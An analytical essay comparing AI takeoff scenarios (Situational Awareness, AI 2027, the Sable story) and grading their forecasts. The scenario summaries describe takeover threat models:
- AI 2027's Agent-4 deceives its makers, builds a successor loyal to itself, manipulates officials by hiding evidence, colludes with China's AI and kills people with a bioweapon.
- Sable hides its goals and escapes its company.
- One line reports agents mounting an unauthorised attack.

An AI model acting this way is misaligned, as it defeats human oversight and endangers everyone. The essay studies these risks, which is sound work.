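|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | AI that can do an AI researcher's job, around 2027 | AI that codes better than anyone, March 2027 | a new AI with unusual reasoning ability, no date |
| Length of takeoff | about a year, perhaps a few months | nine months | no clear length; superintelligence comes late |
| Order of powers | AI research, robotics, other science, industry, weapons | coding and hacking, AI research, politics, factories and weapons | hacking, persuasion, an engineered virus, robots, molecular machines |
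| Step that carries most weight | getting ten times as much from each experiment | fitting decades of research into months | running a large secret operation |

### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner started from his estimates that training compute and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year. In the abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027.

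He then estimated how many AI researchers a leading company could run. With tens of millions of chips, it could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute and the company keeps half of its chips for experiments, that equals about 100 million researchers. Chan and colleagues later estimated 20 million for OpenAI, a fifth as many.

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AI researchers would fit a decade of algorithmic progress, a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, into one year. Research effort would grow a millionfold, but progress would speed up only tenfold because the AI researchers would still need chips for experiments. He assumes they would get ten times as much out of those chips.

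His timetable depends on that factor of ten, for which the evidence is informal. Aschenbrenner reports that colleagues at AI companies thought they could do most projects with a third to a tenth of the compute if they avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. His friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to the best models. Bradbury thinks this is because they lack chips. If so, adding AI researchers without adding chips would not help much either.

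Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had worked on the wrong problems and didn't know what the companies had learned. That may explain why academics contribute little, but it doesn't show that 100 million better-informed researchers could make progress ten times as fast on the same chips. Still, his tenfold figure is close to Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of eight.

In his slower scenario, the last tenth of an AI researcher's job proves hard to automate, so the tenfold speed-up arrives in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He considers an overnight takeoff implausible.

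Aschenbrenner expects AI to master robotics after it masters AI research, because he thinks robots are limited more by software than by hardware. A century of research would then fit into a few years, and the economy might grow by 30% a year or more. AI might take longer to automate biology, which needs laboratory work. The world might therefore reach superintelligence without first seeing a smaller AI-assisted biological attack that could have served as a warning.

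### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a new AI, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because programming is just one part of research. The speedup rises to 10 times by June, 25 times by August and about 50 times by September. In August OpenBrain has an AI that beats people at every part of AI research, and in December it has superintelligence.

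A supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, calculates the length of each stage by estimating how long it would take if only people worked on the software and how much AI would speed it up. According to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the last two stages would take people 19 and 95 years, but in the story they take about three months and one month.

Fitting 95 years of work into a month means going more than 1,000 times as fast. If 1% of that work could not go any faster, that 1% alone would take over 11 months. The 95-year figure is also hard to assess, and the critic who cites it found the reasoning behind it confusing.

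Until this point in the story, nearly everything happens in data centres. In the autumn, researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote two endings. In one, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models. In the other, a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims instead of the company's.

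In that second ending of *AI 2027*, the successor becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials before it has any robots. The US and China then set up special zones for AI-run factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2030, once it no longer needs human workers, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

A million robots a month is about 240 times the rate at which companies shipped humanoids in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count. To reach that rate by the end of 2028, production would have to double about every four months. Judging by IDC's figures, it has recently doubled every five months. The required growth is therefore more plausible than it sounds, although today's robots could not do the work that robots do in the story.

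### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares present their story as one possible path among many, and give no dates. In it, a company called Galvanic has an AI called Sable, which doesn't reason in English. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for a night to try to solve famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable develops aims its makers didn't intend, and hides them. It later copies itself out of the company, acquires money and chips, and recruits people over the internet.

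For a long time Sable avoids building a smarter AI, because it can't be sure that a smarter AI would share its aims. It releases an engineered virus instead, and the survivors hand more and more work to AI and robots. Sable becomes superintelligent and develops molecular machines only after this.

In this story people lose control before the hard takeoff, so Thorstad's and Kelly's objections to rapid self-improvement don't refute it. Its weak point is that an AI that is not yet superintelligent has to steal, hire people and run a laboratory project without anyone tracing the work back to it.

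Parts of the story looked more realistic by the end of 2026. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, though Alpöge had guided Claude for months. OpenAI's agents coordinated an unauthorised attack on another company, but the attack did not stay secret.

### How the dated predictions have done

Most of the checks on these predictions come from people with some stake in the result. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland graded their own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and updated the grades that summer with Brendan Halstead in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For Aschenbrenner's essays, Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) relies on an analysis by Claude. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) is by a blogger who also used Claude and runs a website that tracks the predictions.

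| Prediction | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: the leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | about $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| *AI 2027*: AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| *AI 2027*: China begins merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | no sign of it | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| *Situational Awareness*: AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | at most $60 billion in March | Harris |
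| *Situational Awareness*: freely available models fall far behind | three to six months behind | *Two-year scorecard* |
| *Situational Awareness*: the US government starts its own project by 2027 or 2028 | not by mid-2026, but the deadline has not passed | *Two-year scorecard* |

Both scenarios were more accurate about technology than about politics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reached the same conclusion about Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts of computing and energy held up better than his forecasts of political coalitions. Investment in data centres grew even faster than Aschenbrenner expected.

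In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. By summer they had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

In November, Mowshowitz concluded from METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The two aren't directly comparable, because METR measured overall progress and the scenario tracks only algorithms. METR attributed about a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. If algorithms and compute previously contributed equally to progress, AI made algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast. *AI 2027* gives an algorithmic speed-up of 1.9 times for the end of 2026 and 3 times for January 2027, so Anthropic would be slightly ahead. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's algorithmic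 speed-up would be only about 1.5 times.

The most important predictions are for 2027 and later, and the forecasters have revised them more than once. When they published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model did. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier in early 2026.

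Their story is also faster than their central estimates. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. That summer they accounted for the time it takes to retrain models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One part of the takeoff runs from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make this part take at least six months.

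### From a short takeoff to a single winner

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a single project is more likely to win if the takeoff is short compared with its lead over the next project. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit four months before the United States did, which gives an idea of how long such leads last. If rivals are months behind, the leader will finish a takeoff of days before anyone else starts, but several projects will probably go through a takeoff of decades together. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

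A lead of a given length also gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a developer six months ahead has about 3 times as much as its follower. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lead would equal five years of progress at the recent rate, and the leader would have 100,000 times as much. The table shows the leader's advantage in effective compute, assuming the follower stays the same number of months behind.

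| Lead | Recent pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 46 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | about 2,200 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100,000 times |

These advantages don't last if AI software eventually reaches a ceiling. A follower that is six months behind and has as many chips would reach the same ceiling six months later. The leader would therefore have limited time to turn a better AI into a decisive strategic advantage.

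The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not conquer the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might be less hesitant, since it might lack the moral doubts, uncertainty and internal disagreements that hold governments back.

### Hanson's case for many winners

In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected no runaway winner because he thought most progress consists of many small improvements by firms across the economy, which competitors copy, buy or find for themselves. He expected AI to need a huge stock of knowledge and many specialised tools, so he thought a project that shared these with others would beat one that tried to make everything itself.

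Hanson thought growth could speed up again, as it did in the earlier jumps he described in his work on economic history. Aschenbrenner borrows figures from that work in which the world economy doubled every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under modern industry. Growth sped up in those earlier jumps without any single farm or factory taking over the world.

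Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is different because it is the source of the improvements. Humans, for example, did not share their gains with chimpanzees. He expected a few deep insights about how to build a mind to matter more than a large stock of knowledge, and he doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned.

Events since then have given both of them some support. One general method, training large neural networks, has worked for an enormous range of tasks, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. But the models learned mostly from public writing, and companies have quickly copied one another's methods, as Hanson expected. None of this shows what would happen if AI did nearly all the research inside one company and the company kept the results secret.

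### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world quickly, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly more slowly. He expected companies to use the weaker AI as soon as it is profitable, so the world will already be changing fast when the stronger one arrives. He didn't think the gap between chimpanzees and humans was a counterexample, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful.

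Yudkowsky answered that smooth progress on one measure can still produce a sudden change in what a system can do. He also expected regulation and habit to keep the weaker AI out of much of the economy. The record up to 2026 favours Christiano on the first stage, since AI has made a lot of money well before it could do all of its own research. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead report that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years.

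A continuous takeoff makes a single winner less likely, because the second-best project has an AI almost as good as the leader's, but it doesn't rule one out. The advantages in the table come from smooth growth. If progress became ten times as fast, a company two months ahead would have 46 times the effective compute of its nearest rival.

### How far behind are the rivals?

*AI 2027* put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors in late 2025. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the best American companies were within about two months of one another. One reader objected that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because different companies were ahead at different things.

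Chinese developers were about four months behind in the summer of 2026, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead suspect the true gap was larger, because a four-month gap would have meant that some Chinese model was already as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they did not think one was. The blogger's two-year scorecard puts the best freely available models, which are also Chinese, three to six months behind. A commenter there thought they were much further behind.

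Most of these comparisons use models that the public can try. Early in 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project guessed that customers got the best coding agents only about a month after a company's own staff. Mowshowitz reported that by November, companies had unreleased models clearly stronger than their public ones. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also keeps its best models to itself. Rivals can't learn from the answers of a model they can't use, and they may not know how far behind they are.

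### Would dominance need new machines?

Aschenbrenner makes the military case in another essay in the series, *The Free World Must Prevail*. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally one-sided war, because AI could do decades of military research in that time. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if the takeoff were fast enough.

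But the coalition had spent those decades building its weapons as well as designing them. If an automated economy takes a year to double, its output grows by only about 40% in six months. A government could still make far more of one weapon by taking over factories that make other things, if those factories could produce it.

Nuclear weapons would make it harder for the first system to dominate. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines, that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. This would require large numbers of new machines. The attack would also have to work almost perfectly the first time, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

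Hacking would not require factories, and Aschenbrenner thinks it might be enough to shut down a rival's armed forces. But it would be risky, because the attacker could not fully test the plan in advance and some military systems are not connected to outside networks.

Aschenbrenner also cites Hernán Cortés, who set out with about 500 Spaniards to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Aschenbrenner credits better technology and cunning, but Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents. Cortés won largely by persuading local people to fight on his side, and an AI could try to do that without building anything.

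The AI in the darker ending of *AI 2027* does roughly this. It gives officials excellent advice, trades favours and makes sure they see no evidence against it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think their story would work even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already want to trust it. The AI avoids an open coup because people could still switch it off.

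An AI that its own government trusts could therefore use software alone to gain control of an existing army. To defeat a rival state with nuclear weapons and its own advanced AI, it would probably also need new machines and time to build them.

### Secrecy, theft and rivals' responses

In *AI 2027*, China narrows OpenBrain's lead by stealing one of its models, but the gap later starts to widen again. Chinese spies steal the model in under two hours by copying about 4% of it from each of 25 servers, but they can't steal the chips. Six months later, China has 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. AI makes China's research 10 times as fast and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast.

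Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). People discussing Harris's evaluation saw no public evidence of such a theft by spring 2026, though one pointed out that successful spying might not be visible yet. Some thought China had less need to steal because its companies could train their models on answers from American models, a technique called distillation.

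The *Two-year scorecard* concludes that if anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, secrecy only delays rivals. A few months might be enough for the leader to dominate in a hard takeoff, but would hardly matter in one lasting decades.

A fast takeoff could lead to war before any AI was able to dominate, because rivals who saw it coming might attack before it finished. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, and some Chinese officials want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. A faster or more secret takeoff would give rivals less chance to react.

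The weaker side might also bargain. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, China's AI is only a few months behind and recognises what the American one is doing. The two agree to support each other against humans, and later hand control to a new AI that serves both. Even with a nine-month takeoff, Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not end this version with one system defeating all the others.

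Governments could try to agree on limits first. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be too unstable, because any country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage. He would rather the United States build a large lead and use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the takeoff. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants the US and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), he hopes to stretch the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If the best American companies are still within about two months of one another, none could pause alone for six months and expect to stay ahead.
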